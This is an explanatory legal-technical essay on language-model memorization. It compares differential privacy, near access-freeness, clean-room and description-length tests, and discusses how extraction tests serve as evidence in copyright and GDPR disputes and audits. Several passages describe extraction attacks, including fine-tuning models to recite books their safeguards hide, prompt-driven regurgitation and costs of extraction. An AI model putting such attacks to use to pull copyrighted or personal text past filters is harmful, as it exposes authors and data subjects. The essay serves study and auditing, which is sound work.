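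The guarantee covers the trained model and anything people later do with it. No prompt, decoding method or future algorithm can get around it without going back to the training data. It therefore fits Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization well, since that definition also includes reconstruction methods that nobody has invented yet.

What differential privacy protects depends on what the developer counts as a record. If each web page is a record, a text that appears on one page gets the full protection. If the text appears on 20 pages, removing it means removing 20 records, and each removal can change the probability of a given model output by a factor of up to e^ε. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the total factor can be as high as e²⁰, or about 485 million.

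For a ten-digit phone number, a blind guess succeeds about once in ten billion attempts. If one page in the training data contains the number, a guarantee of ε = 1 keeps the chance below 3 in ten billion, but if 20 pages contain it, the guarantee allows a chance as high as 4.9%. The actual chance may be lower, but a developer who advertises "ε = 1" has promised very little to someone whose number appears on 20 pages.

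Differential privacy therefore works best for the phone number in the third test case, which appeared only once. It does little to protect the opening chapter of a popular novel, which many websites copy and quote. It also does little to stop a model from reciting a standard licence, but nobody needs protection in that case. It cannot prevent the false accusation, because no record contains it. A developer could treat everything about one person, or every copy of one book, as a single record, but would first have to find all of that material. This may be impossible for a family secret spread over dozens of messages.

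### Whether it prevents singling out

Recital 26 of the GDPR names only one way of identifying someone, "singling out". Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, turned the phrase into a mathematical test. An attacker looks at what a procedure has released about a dataset and writes a description, such as "born on 15 March". The description isolates a person if it fits exactly one person in the dataset.

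Isolating someone is not much of an achievement by itself. In a dataset of 365 random people, "born on 15 March" fits exactly one of them with a probability of

365 × 1/365 × (364/365)³⁶⁴ ≈ 37%,

and the attacker can write it without seeing any released data. Now suppose that an attacker's descriptions are as specific as "born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch, concert pianist", and that they isolate someone 10% of the time. That is a lower rate, but a blind guess this specific would almost never fit anyone in so small a group. Cohen and Nissim therefore compare an attacker with someone who guesses blindly at the same level of detail. A procedure is secure if no attacker does significantly better.

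Differential privacy provably passes this test. Writing such descriptions would require learning something about the particular dataset that does not hold for the population it came from, and differential privacy limits that kind of learning. An older technique, k-anonymity, fails. It blurs the published details until every combination fits at least k people in the dataset, but a combination can still be very specific. An attacker can pick a group of k people sharing one of these combinations and add a random condition that fits one person in k. This again isolates someone about 37% of the time, but now with a description that a blind guesser would have almost no chance of getting right.

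The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, had concluded the opposite, that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, while differential privacy "may not". Cohen and Nissim reply that the Working Party offered no mathematical analysis, and their attack on k-anonymity is hard to rebut.

Their result in favor of differential privacy is less useful to the developer of a language model, because it assumes that each person has at most one row in the dataset and that the rows are independent draws from one population. Web text satisfies neither condition. A technique that fails the test under these assumptions cannot be relied on to protect people in general, but passing under them does not show that a technique protects people when the training data is web text. Two releases can also each pass the test and still expose someone when combined. In Cohen and Nissim's example, one release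 contains an encryption key and the other contains a person's row encrypted with that key.

Cohen and Nissim consider their test necessary but not sufficient for anonymity, since an attacker may also link records or infer facts about people. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes the test as meant to show that whoever fails it does not comply with the GDPR. This goes too far, because failing the test shows only that the data is not anonymous, and an organization may still process personal data if it has a lawful ground.

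Differential privacy suits the EDPB's standard in one respect, because its guarantee covers every record, however unusual. But the EDPB gives no figure, so a developer cannot translate that standard into a value of ε.

### Near access-freeness

Differential privacy can be stricter than copyright law requires. A few bits may be enough to reveal a patient's diagnosis, but copying that little of a novel does not infringe copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore proposed a guarantee that restricts only what a model outputs. They based it on the two things an American claimant has to prove, access and substantial similarity.

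For every copyrighted work C, the developer designates a "safe" model, trained without C. The real model, p, is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every output y and every such work,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x).

The same limit then applies to any group of outputs, including all those that a court would find substantially similar to C.

Suppose the safe model would produce a passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. This is a cautious assumption, since even the most predictable unseen passages in the matched-book test were less likely than that. If k = 20 bits, the real model's probability is at most 2²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, which is too low for anyone to see the passage in practice. If k = 50 bits, the limit is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 89,000, so a service that answered the same prompt a million times could output the passage about 11 times. At 67 bits the limit exceeds 1, so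 it no longer restricts how often the model can output the passage.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every possible output they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If one half-model has memorized a passage, the other still gives it a tiny probability, and the tiny one counts. The resulting k depends on the overlap between the half-models, which is the sum of those lower probabilities before rescaling:

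k ≤ log₂(1 / overlap).

In one example, each of two half-models reproduces a different copyrighted work half the time, and the two behave the same the rest of the time. Their outputs overlap by 50%, so k is at most 1 bit, and the combined model never reproduces either work.

The method relies on keeping each work in only one half. A standard licence will be in both halves, so the combined model can still recite it, which is harmless. The much-quoted passages of *Beloved* will probably be in both halves too. The fifth test case, a new story about a protected character, is also difficult. The definition covers retellings, but a "safe" model may have learned the character from reviews and fan fiction, in which case its probability of producing such a story is not small.

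Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a model could encode its whole training set and still satisfy near access-freeness, as long as it never output the text. The definition therefore does not settle whether the weights are a copy. A developer who published both half-models would gain little under the functional test that Lemley and Cooper predict, because anyone could run one half-model alone and extract what it had memorized.

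*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026), a successor, avoids splitting the data. It pairs an ordinary model with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At every token, the method blends the two models' probabilities and limits how far the blend can move from the small model. Any allowance left over from harmless tokens carries forward, and the allowance starts smaller when the prompt looks like memorized text. On passages from 16 copyrighted novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the ordinary model and the small one. With Llama 3.1 70B, it took about 1.1 times as long as normal decoding.

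The default guarantee from He and colleagues is much weaker than the one in the worked example because it limits the average divergence from the safe model, not the divergence for each output. Suppose again that the safe model produces a passage with probability 10⁻²⁰. A model that recited the passage 31% of the time and otherwise copied the safe model would have an average divergence of about 20 bits. Under the stricter definition, a 20-bit limit would allow a probability of only 10⁻¹⁴. Their method is unlikely to behave this way because it spreads its allowance over many tokens. He and colleagues also offer a version that uses the stricter measure. A lawyer who reads that a system "satisfies near access-freeness" should ask which measure the developer used.

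### Influence that copyright permits and similarity it forbids

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, object to both differential privacy and near access-freeness as tests for infringement because both treat a work's influence as the danger, whereas copyright allows a great deal of influence and even encourages it. In *Nichols v. Universal*, an appeals court let a film studio reuse the outline of a play in which the child of a Jewish father marries the child of an Irish father. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, the Supreme Court accepted that a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use. A model trained without the song would hardly ever produce the parody, so near access-freeness with a strict limit on k would suppress it.

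Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that this problem would remain even if the safe model for the song could learn whatever the law allows people to take from it. The real model has to stay close to the safe models for all works at once. If the safe model for an unrelated novel has learned nothing from the song, the parody is just as improbable under that model, so the guarantee still makes the real model unlikely to produce it.

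A model can also meet the same definitions and still produce infringing images. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith licensed a portrait of the singer Prince as a reference for one illustration by Andy Warhol, who made 16 works from it. A model trained on Warhol's versions but not on the photograph would count as safe with respect to the photograph. Its images could still infringe Goldsmith's copyright, because Warhol's versions contain Goldsmith's expression.

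Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, accepts these points but thinks they refute a claim nobody makes. In Cohen's view, a mathematical condition can be useful without reproducing copyright law. It can be too strict, which leaves room for improvement, but it must not be too lenient. This is a reasonable argument for using such a condition as a precaution, but not as a test for deciding lawsuits. It also does not defend near access-freeness in the Goldsmith example, where that condition is too lenient.

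Cohen also reports an objection by Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann to the legal idea behind near access-freeness. They argue that someone who has copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they might have produced the same thing without it. Cohen agrees, because if the output is similar to a work in the training data, the defendant did have access to that work through the model. Any legal value the guarantee has comes from making such outputs rare.

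Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose changing the law so that an output infringes a work if the system could not have generated it without that work in its training data. They find that as the body of existing works grows, this rule eventually stops restricting AI if very unusual works are rare enough, but may keep restricting it if they are more common. The rule would be looser than current law in some cases and stricter in others. A passage that the model could have learned from a fan page might be lawful, while an imitation of one very distinctive book's style might infringe, although copyright does not currently protect style.

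### How a near access-free model can copy verbatim

Cohen's main technical result is that near access-freeness does not rule out verbatim copying. A training method could build a table linking a summary of each work's ideas to its full text. Suppose the training data is split between two models, and only one has Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* in its table. A user who has never read the book asks for rhyming advice about getting through life, in words that match the summary. The model with the book in its table returns it with certainty, while the other gives the exact text a probability of, say, 10⁻²⁰. The combined model takes the lower of the two probabilities for each text, then rescales. The lower probability is zero for every text except the book, so the combined model returns the book every time.

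This is consistent with the theorem of Vyas and colleagues. The overlap for this prompt is 10⁻²⁰, so k can be as high as 66.4 bits. That is just enough to raise a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to 1, so the theorem provides no protection here.

A small k for every prompt is not enough either, because the guarantee covers one prompt at a time. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a coin flip, 0 or 1, and the real model answers the nth prompt with the nth bit of its training data. The probability of the correct bit doubles from one half to 1, so k = 1. Someone could still extract a 500,000-byte novel with four million prompts.

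Nobody would build either model for ordinary use. The examples show that the definition permits copying, not that real systems copy in this way. Cohen does describe some evidence from a working image model. In an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, repeated prompting with a picture's original caption raised the chance of an infringing image from 0.40% to 13.64%. With prompts optimized for the attack, the chance rose from 8.52% to 77.36%. Cohen considers this good but not conclusive evidence, because the attacked version differed from the published algorithm.

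### Clean-room protection

Companies that reverse-engineer a rival's product sometimes use a "clean room". The engineers receive a description of what the product does but never see the product itself, so any resemblance is their own work. Cohen's alternative to near access-freeness is based on a hypothetical user in a similar position. This user works with the model as usual, with any number of prompts, but the model is trained only on what remains of the training data after removing everything that derives from a given work.

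A user is "β-blameless" if, for every work removed in this way, the user's chance of producing something substantially similar to that work, or to any other protected work outside the training data, is at most β. A training method is "(κ, β)-clean" if every β-blameless user's chance of copying any protected work with the real model is at most κ. This definition covers whole conversations and users who know a work's ideas, so under mild assumptions it excludes models that let users copy works whose wording they do not know.

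Cohen proves that differentially private training achieves this if the dataset is "golden", which means that at most one item in it derives from any one copyrighted work. If the dataset gives access to N copyrighted works, the user's risk is at most

κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

If ε = 5, N = 200,000 (roughly the size of Books3) and δ is ignored, the risk is about 30 million times β. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A famous novelist who accepts a risk of one in a billion needs about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cohen gives 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵ for these two users, but the formula gives the smaller values.) Cohen guesses that a careful person can achieve a β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, so the guarantee would just about cover the toast but not the novel.

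The assumption about the data is hard to meet. A golden dataset may contain the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. Removing duplicates is therefore not enough, and someone with legal knowledge has to judge which works derive from which. Buying licences does not solve the problem, since a dataset could contain several licensed adaptations of the same novel. The problem also affects He and colleagues' safe model, because an openly licensed page may quote a protected book. Cohen thinks that a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a general language model from scratch is hopeless. The guarantee is more realistic for further training on a small, curated collection.

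The assumption about users is also weak, because nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. People sometimes reproduce a half-remembered tune without realizing it. Cohen admits having no good argument that careful people can avoid this, except that most of them seem to do so every day.

### Similarity as description length

*Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) uses mathematics to help a court measure how much one work takes from another, rather than to prevent copying.

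The two sides each write a computer program that outputs the disputed work. The claimant's program may use the original work, and the defendant's may not use its protected parts. Both get the unprotected material for free, such as facts, ideas and older works. The cost of a program is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time, which discourages programs that simply try every possibility. The similarity is the difference:

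similarity = cost without the original − cost with the original.

If the original does not help, the result is about zero. If the disputed work is an exact copy, the claimant's program needs only an instruction to copy, while the defendant's has to describe all the protected expression, so the result is close to that expression's full description length.

Unlike text matching, this method can detect an unauthorized translation. Both programs have to specify the translator's own choices, so they make little difference to the comparison, but only the defendant's program has to supply the story and its sentences.

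Scheffler and colleagues tested the idea on past cases. In *Feist*, a publisher had copied 1,309 listings from a rival's phone book into a directory of 46,878. Names and numbers are facts, so both programs are given them and must then specify which listings to include. The difference is close to zero, consistent with the Supreme Court's finding of no infringement. The phone number in the third test case would score zero for the same reason. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble*, about the rules of a sweepstakes, the court denied protection because there were so few ways to express them. If there were 16 sensible wordings, the defendant's program would need only four extra bits to pick one.

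These results depend on what the court includes in the free material. In the fifth test case, the new story scores low if the court treats the plot and character as ideas and high if it treats them as expression, which is what the parties would dispute. Scheffler and colleagues state openly that judges have to separate ideas from expression first. It would therefore be fairer to say that the framework leaves this distinction to the court than to say, as Elkin-Koren and colleagues do, that the framework overlooks it.

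They also set no threshold for infringement, and a count of bits may be a poor guide to one. The 300 words that *The Nation* took from Gerald Ford's memoir come to less than two kilobytes, yet the Supreme Court gave great weight to their importance. A high score does not prove copying either, because two poets who independently wrote the same poem would get the maximum score. No algorithm can find the shortest possible program in general, so a court would have to compare the programs the parties submit, which might favor the side with better programmers.

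*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a European framework that measures the elements of a story more directly. It breaks similarity down into features such as plot structure, character development and narrative voice, and is designed to score only what EU law protects. Judges describe their reasoning in terms closer to these features than to a number of bits. But the framework treats "substantial similarity", an American term, as a requirement of EU law. Under the Court of Justice's furniture judgment, recognizable reuse of a small creative element can be enough to infringe, so a defendant with a low overall score could still be liable.

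### What remains for a judge

| Method | What it can establish | What a judge or regulator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | One record had a limited effect on the model, whatever attack someone uses | Whether the records match people or works, and whether ε is small enough |
| Test for singling out | A technique that fails does not make data anonymous | Whether a technique that passes also prevents linking and inference |
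| Near access-freeness | Copying in response to one prompt is rare, if it is rare for the safe model | Whether the safe model really lacked the work's expression, and whether the weights are a copy |
| Clean-room protection | A careful user is unlikely to copy by accident | Which works derive from which, and whether the user was careful |
| Description length | How much the original helps in producing the disputed work | What is protected, whether anyone copied it, and how much is too much |

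None of these methods addresses fair use, and none deals with false statements about real people.

Four of the five guarantees concern what a system is likely to do, while a copyright claimant usually has an output that already exists. A developer cannot answer that claim by proving that the output had a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁴. If a long passage appears despite such a limit, the most likely explanation is that an assumption behind the proof was false, for example because the work was in both halves of the data. The proof would still be useful evidence of the precautions the developer took, which can matter where the law considers fault. Under American copyright law, an innocent infringer is still liable, though innocence can reduce the damages.

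## What an extraction test proves in court and in an audit

Mathematical guarantees limit what a model is likely to do, but most disputes start with something a model has already done. Someone prompted it and got text that matches a known work or reveals a real person's details. Lawyers may then rely on that one match to prove four different things:

1. The text was in the training data.
2. The model memorized it.
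3. Users are likely to see it.
4. Somebody broke the law.

A match can be good evidence for one of these and nearly worthless for another.

### What each claim needs

The simplest way to prove that a text was in the training data is to search the data, but developers rarely publish it, so a claimant usually needs a court order. Without access, a long match between the model's output and the text is good indirect evidence that the model learned those words somewhere, but it doesn't show which copy they came from. The source of the copy can matter a great deal. Anthropic, for example, paid $1.5 billion over pirated files, not over the training itself.

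*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, by Xinyue Liu and colleagues, shows how hard it is to trace the copy a model trained on. After extracting text from commercial models, the researchers took the 50 longest passages from each of 81 books and searched for them in two collections of web text totaling more than eight trillion tokens. About 90% of the longest passages had no identical match, but when the search ignored capitals and punctuation, only about 13% of the passages over 150 words had no match. The researchers also found 80 of the 81 books in the pirate collections Books3 or Library Genesis, and they call these findings together "strong circumstantial evidence" that some of the models trained on pirated copies. That seems too strong, because the web could have supplied most of the long passages, and a well-known book is likely to be in a pirate collection whether or not a developer used it.

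Proof of memorization requires a comparison with text the model cannot have seen. In *First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. The tester scores the disputed passage, usually by its extraction probability, scores N comparable unseen passages in the same way, and calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If 999 control passages that the model never saw in training all score lower than the passage from the claimant's book, p is 1/1,000. An expert claiming an error rate of one in 10,000 therefore needs at least 9,999 controls. American judges may consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, and a test without controls has no known error rate.

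The error rate applies to each passage separately. A newspaper that tests 10,000 articles at a rate of 0.1% should expect about ten to pass even if the model memorized none of them, and it would mislead the court by presenting only those ten. The tester also has to choose the prompts, the scoring and the error rate before seeing any scores. Sometimes no close control exists. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so an expert would have to compare the old ones with recent mysteries by other writers or with English prose in general, and should tell the court that the comparison is not a close one.

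Cooper and colleagues judge extraction evidence by comparing the number of attempts needed to produce a passage with the number that similar unseen text would take. They are answering the popular objection that a program picking words at random will eventually produce any text. Luck is not a serious explanation when the passage is many orders of magnitude more probable than similar unseen text.

A test on the bare weights reveals little about whether users are likely to see the text, because that depends on what they ask and on the deployed system's filters. Searching a random sample of real conversations for long matches would provide much better evidence. Filters may also leave useful records. When Liu and colleagues prompted Gemini, it sometimes returned an empty answer with "RECITATION" as the reason and the name of the book. If Google logs these events, the logs would show how often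 ordinary requests make the model start reciting, and from which books.

An extraction score cannot prove that somebody broke the law, because that requires a comparison with the protected parts of the work and a ruling on any exceptions. A low score is not a defense either, since a new story that reuses a protected character and plot may infringe even if none of its text matches the original.

Nicholas Carlini, who led the 2021 study of GPT-2, warned about such uses of the research in a 2025 essay, *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright and generative AI*. Haviv and colleagues summarize three of its cautions: the papers are about personal information, they do not describe a model's average behavior, and they report lower bounds, not estimates of the total. Researchers studying personal information have no reason to ask whether an email address they recover is original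 expression. Because the researchers were trying to make the model fail, a claimant cannot present an attack's success rate as the rate at which ordinary users receive copied text. A developer also cannot cite a low figure as proof that its model memorized little, since a better attack may find more. The papers are still good evidence that models memorize text, and this applies to poems as well as email addresses.

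### The dispute over fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, and several companies let customers do it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand detailed plot summaries into full prose. In some experiments they fine-tuned on one author's work and tested a different book by the same author. In others they fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's work and tested 51 books by 32 other writers. None of the test books was in the fine-tuning data, so any memorized text had to come from earlier training.

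The researchers reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with unbroken passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. They argued that these results undermine recent fair use rulings, which gave weight to developers' measures to prevent regurgitation.

Prospective plaintiffs noticed. Cooper published a detailed critique after some of them asked about citing the study in current and future copyright suits. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text and that the long passages are genuine. The objection is to the figure of 85–90%, which the researchers calculated as follows:

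1. They split a book into excerpts of roughly 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one at half its length, keeping the order of events.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote 100 versions of each excerpt from its summary.
3. A program looked for every run of five or more consecutive words that appeared both in a version and anywhere in the book. It removed stretches of five or more words that were also in the summary.
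4. The book's coverage was the share of its words that fell inside at least one remaining match.

A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, or about 100 times as much text as the book. In Cooper's invented example, one output contains the phrase "two cups on the table". If the book uses that phrase six times, all six count as covered. A match usually has to be at least about 37 words long, because a five-word phrase can easily match by coincidence.

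The summaries may also supply the words that the test counts as memorized. Suppose a summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo who decides with his companion Sam to go down to the marsh. A capable model may well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and if the book contains those eight words, they count as memorized. The program does not remove them, because the summary does not contain five of them in a row. According to Cooper, the published code even instructed GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave out no detail.

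The study's own results show why coverage is a poor way to rank books. These are for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on other books by the same author:

| Book | Coverage | Longest match in one output | Matches of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Conversations with Friends* (Sally Rooney) | 45% | 21 words | 1 |
| *Atonement* (Ian McEwan) | 31% | 149 words | 29 |
| *Never Let Me Go* (Kazuo Ishiguro) | 61% | 225 words | 117 |

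By coverage, GPT-4o memorized more of Rooney's *Conversations with Friends* than of McEwan's *Atonement*, but the long matches are strong evidence of memorization for McEwan's novel and weak evidence for Rooney's. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper found coverage of 20–51% but no match longer than 20 words in any single output.

The current text of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* does not mention Cooper's note but does address parts of it. It reports match lengths, which Cooper had found missing. Matches of five to nine words account for 76.6% of the covered words in the cross-author experiments and 89.8% in the single-author ones. Average coverage was 48.5% and 35.2% respectively, so matches of ten words or more make up very roughly 11% and 4% of an average book. These figures largely confirm Cooper's main criticism.

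The study also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Pairs of unrelated books cover only 0.9% of each other on average. When the researchers compared a book with what the fine-tuned models had written for an unrelated book, average coverage was 11.1%, more than the 7.4% that ordinary GPT-4o scored when prompted with summaries of the right book. The 11.1% is about 23% of the average they report as memorization across authors, and about 32% of the average for a single author. The score therefore seems partly to measure how much an output sounds like a novel.

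This control still leaves out the summaries of the tested book, so it cannot show how much they leak. Cooper had asked for the full procedure to be run on books published after the models' training, but the study does not include that test. It did find almost no correlation between how much a summary shares with an excerpt and the length of the resulting match, across some 73,000 combinations of excerpt and model. This is a reasonable defense of the long passages, which Cooper never disputed, but a weak defense of the coverage figure, because the researchers used only the longest match for each excerpt and most of the coverage comes from short matches.

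A plaintiff could reasonably cite the long passages to show that a model memorized parts of a particular book and that its safeguards had only hidden them. The 85–90% figure would be easy to attack in cross-examination, and it is poor evidence that a model's output could replace a book. The matches are scattered through other text, possibly out of order, and a reader would need the book to find and arrange them.

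### Why failure proves less than success

A valid extraction proves memorization, but a failed attempt does not rule it out. In the fine-tuning study's main test of 81 books, GPT-4o's longest match before fine-tuning was 26 words. A court that had seen only that result might have concluded that the model had memorized almost nothing, yet after fine-tuning the same model produced passages of more than 200 words.

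Failures do carry some weight if the tester reports how many there were. Suppose that 1,000 independent samples from one prompt never contain the passage. If the extraction probability q were 0.3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, because

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that q is below about 0.3% for that prompt and those settings. This is useful evidence about what users will see, though a service that answers the same prompt a million times could still output the passage up to about 3,000 times. It is not evidence about other prompts, and it is only weak evidence about what the weights encode.

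Because of this asymmetry, it matters who has the burden of proof. In an American copyright case, the claimant has to prove copying and the developer has to prove fair use. If claimants must also prove memorization using only a public chatbot, developers of closed systems have a large advantage, because they hold the weights, training data and usage logs, and their filters can block the claimant's tests. But a developer cannot be expected to prove that no method will ever extract a book, because nobody could prove that.

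A workable compromise would require the claimant to present one valid extraction from the work in question, with controls. The developer would then have to search its training data for the work and run an agreed test on the weights, with a fixed number of attempts. Requiring an extraction first would prevent speculative demands for a company's data. It would also exclude some claimants whose works the model has memorized, because filters block their extraction attempts. Courts might accept other evidence in those cases, such as filter logs.

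A developer that relies on its safeguards to defend its training as fair use should have to show that it tested them seriously. If it sells fine-tuning, those tests should include fine-tuned models. European data protection law already places a similar burden on developers.

### How much effort should count

In the *New York Times* case, the parties argued about how the newspaper had obtained its examples. OpenAI told the court in February 2024 that the *Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had put parts of its own articles into the prompts. The *Times* replied that it had simply used the opening words or sentences of the articles.

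Neither account gives a reason to doubt that the model memorized the passages. The opening of an article does not contain the paragraphs that follow, and tens of thousands of attempts are far too few to produce long passages by luck. The number of attempts matters more for estimating how often ordinary readers would see such passages. The complaint included 100 examples, so if OpenAI's count is right, each took hundreds of attempts on average. Both sides could calculate a success rate from a full log of the prompts, settings and failures, but not from a list of the best examples.

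The effort an extraction takes can also affect who is responsible for the output. Haviv and colleagues emphasize the user's role in choosing a specific prompt and supplying prior information. They cite *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), in which an appeals court held that owning a machine that others use for illegal copying is not enough for direct liability.

The effort an extraction attack requires helps decide whether the GDPR applies at all, because the test considers only means "reasonably likely" to be used. If an attack takes a lot of effort, the model may fall outside the GDPR, whereas under copyright law the same effort might only weaken a claim of market harm.

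Courts and authorities should compare the cost of an extraction attack with the value of what it yields to the attacker. Extracting *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $120, which makes no sense for someone who can buy the paperback. But a stalker might pay that much for a home address that is not for sale anywhere.

Cooper criticizes Liu and colleagues for not reporting their costs, and estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost between $11,500 and $14,400, or about $140 to $180 per book for scattered fragments. That is a fair response to the suggestion that readers could use this method to avoid paying for books. But most of the money went to generating 100 versions of every excerpt to measure coverage, and Cooper puts the cost of fine-tuning at only about $300. Someone who wanted a single scene would pay much less, though they could not be sure of getting the author's words.

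### Designing an audit

An audit usually concerns a whole model, whereas a lawsuit concerns particular works or people. The European Data Protection Board tells authorities to consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of a developer's tests, and names these attacks as examples:

- attribute inference, which guesses a fact about someone in the training data, and membership inference, which guesses whether their record was there
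- exfiltration, which moves data out of a system without permission
- regurgitation of training data
- model inversion, which works backwards from a model's outputs to the data behind them, such as a face
- reconstruction, which rebuilds training records from the model

Only the regurgitation test closely resembles the experiments on books, so a developer that submits only text-matching results has left most of the list untested. The Board does not specify how many attempts to make or how many successes are too many, so the auditor has to decide both in advance and report them with the results.

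Random samples are of limited use when the law protects every individual. Suppose an auditor picks 300 people at random from the training data, tries to extract their phone numbers and gets none. The auditor can be 95% confident that the attack would expose fewer than about 1% of the people in the data, but if the data covers a million people, that could still be almost 10,000. The auditor should also test people whose records are unusual or appear many times, and some whose number appears only once, as in the third test case. People whose numbers were not in the training data can serve as controls.

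To calculate an overall memorization rate, Cooper and colleagues recommend subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of training passages that pass the test. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the corrected rate for OLMo 2 32B was 2.64% on 50-token Wikipedia passages and 1.06% on ten-token passages. Without the subtraction and a matching threshold, the results for the shorter passages would have greatly overstated the model's memorization.

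Matching outputs against training data will never find a false accusation that the model made up. To find one, an auditor has to ask the deployed system about real people, repeat each question many times and check the answers against reliable records. The repetition shows whether the system produces an error about a person rarely or consistently.

The table lists what would answer each legal question. Where the law gives no figure, the tester has to choose and defend a threshold.

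| Legal question | Test | Threshold | Control | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on this work? | Search the training data, or else look for long matches | An identical or nearly identical copy, or a match too long for chance | Similar works published after training | Training data, or at least the model's outputs |
| Does the model encode the work? | Extraction probability of each passage | Higher than comparable unseen text, at an error rate fixed in advance | A later book by the same author, without its quotations | Weights or token probabilities |
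| Can someone get the work out easily? | Beam search, or sampling with a fixed number of attempts | No legal figure; for example, a 95% chance within 100,000 attempts | The same unseen text | Weights, or the deployed system for its users |
| Are ordinary users likely to see it? | Search a random sample of real conversations for long matches | No legal figure; report the rate and its margin of error | Answers on events after training | Usage and filter logs |
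| Does an output infringe copyright? | Compare it with the protected parts of the work | Substantial similarity in the US, recognizable creative elements in the EU | Older works and stock elements, to identify what is unprotected | The output and the original |
| Could the output replace the work? | Evidence of sales, prices and readers' choices | No fixed figure | Sales of similar works that the model cannot reproduce | Market data and complete outputs |
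| Does the model contain personal data under the GDPR? | Targeted and random attacks of the kinds the Board lists | An "insignificant" likelihood for every person, with no figure | People whose data was not in the training set | Training data, weights and the deployed system |
| Does the system make false statements about a person? | Repeated questions about that person | Any inaccurate statement; repetition shows a lasting problem | Reliable records about the person | The deployed system |

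## Which safeguards answer which legal risk

Suppose an audit finds a copyrighted novel in a chatbot's model. The developer can add a filter that blocks the text or, at far greater expense, train a new model without the book. If liability depends only on what users receive, the filter may be enough and a new model would waste money. If the weights themselves are an infringing copy, as the Munich court held for song lyrics, the filter leaves that copy in place. The same problem arises in data protection law. A filter can keep a chatbot from giving out someone's phone number, but if the weights contain the number as personal data, the developer is still storing it.

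Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that developers' choices of training data and training procedure determine what a model memorizes, while their design of the whole system affects how much of it users see.

### Excluding or licensing data

A developer that leaves a book out of the training data does not copy it for training, and the model cannot memorize it from that file. But the model may still learn the text from other pages. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model, collected 50-token passages that it could complete word for word from the first half, deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When they also deleted text that partly overlapped with the passages, the figure fell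 to about 1%.

An exclusion list therefore has to cover quotations and altered copies as well as the book itself. It should also omit text that nobody minds being copied. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the removal test on the open model OLMo 2 1B and found many licences and other boilerplate among the memorized passages. Removing a freely copyable licence, such as the one in the second test case, would bring no legal benefit.

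Excluding works from the training data is less reliable at preventing new works that depict a protected character. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, because people had released their own photographs of him under those licences.

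Licensing answers a copyright claim without removing anything, if the licence covers training, the model and its outputs. It does not answer a complaint from someone whose phone number appears in the licensed text. Lemley and Cooper think that licensing all training content is unrealistic, and that developers can't license only the memorized works because finding them takes too much computation. Testing about 0.1% of the books in Books3 took more than a year of processor time. At that rate, the whole collection would take over a thousand years on one processor, but a company with 10,000 processors could finish in about five weeks. Computation is therefore a greater obstacle for academics than for large developers, although books are only a small part of a model's training data.

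### Removing duplicates

Web data contains a lot of repeated text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. The researchers used two programs to remove duplicates. One deletes any passage of at least 50 tokens that also occurs elsewhere in the collection. The other finds nearly identical pages, such as flight advertisements with different cities and dates, by comparing the short word sequences that whole documents share. Models trained on the cleaned data produced memorized text about a tenth as often and were no worse at predicting new text.

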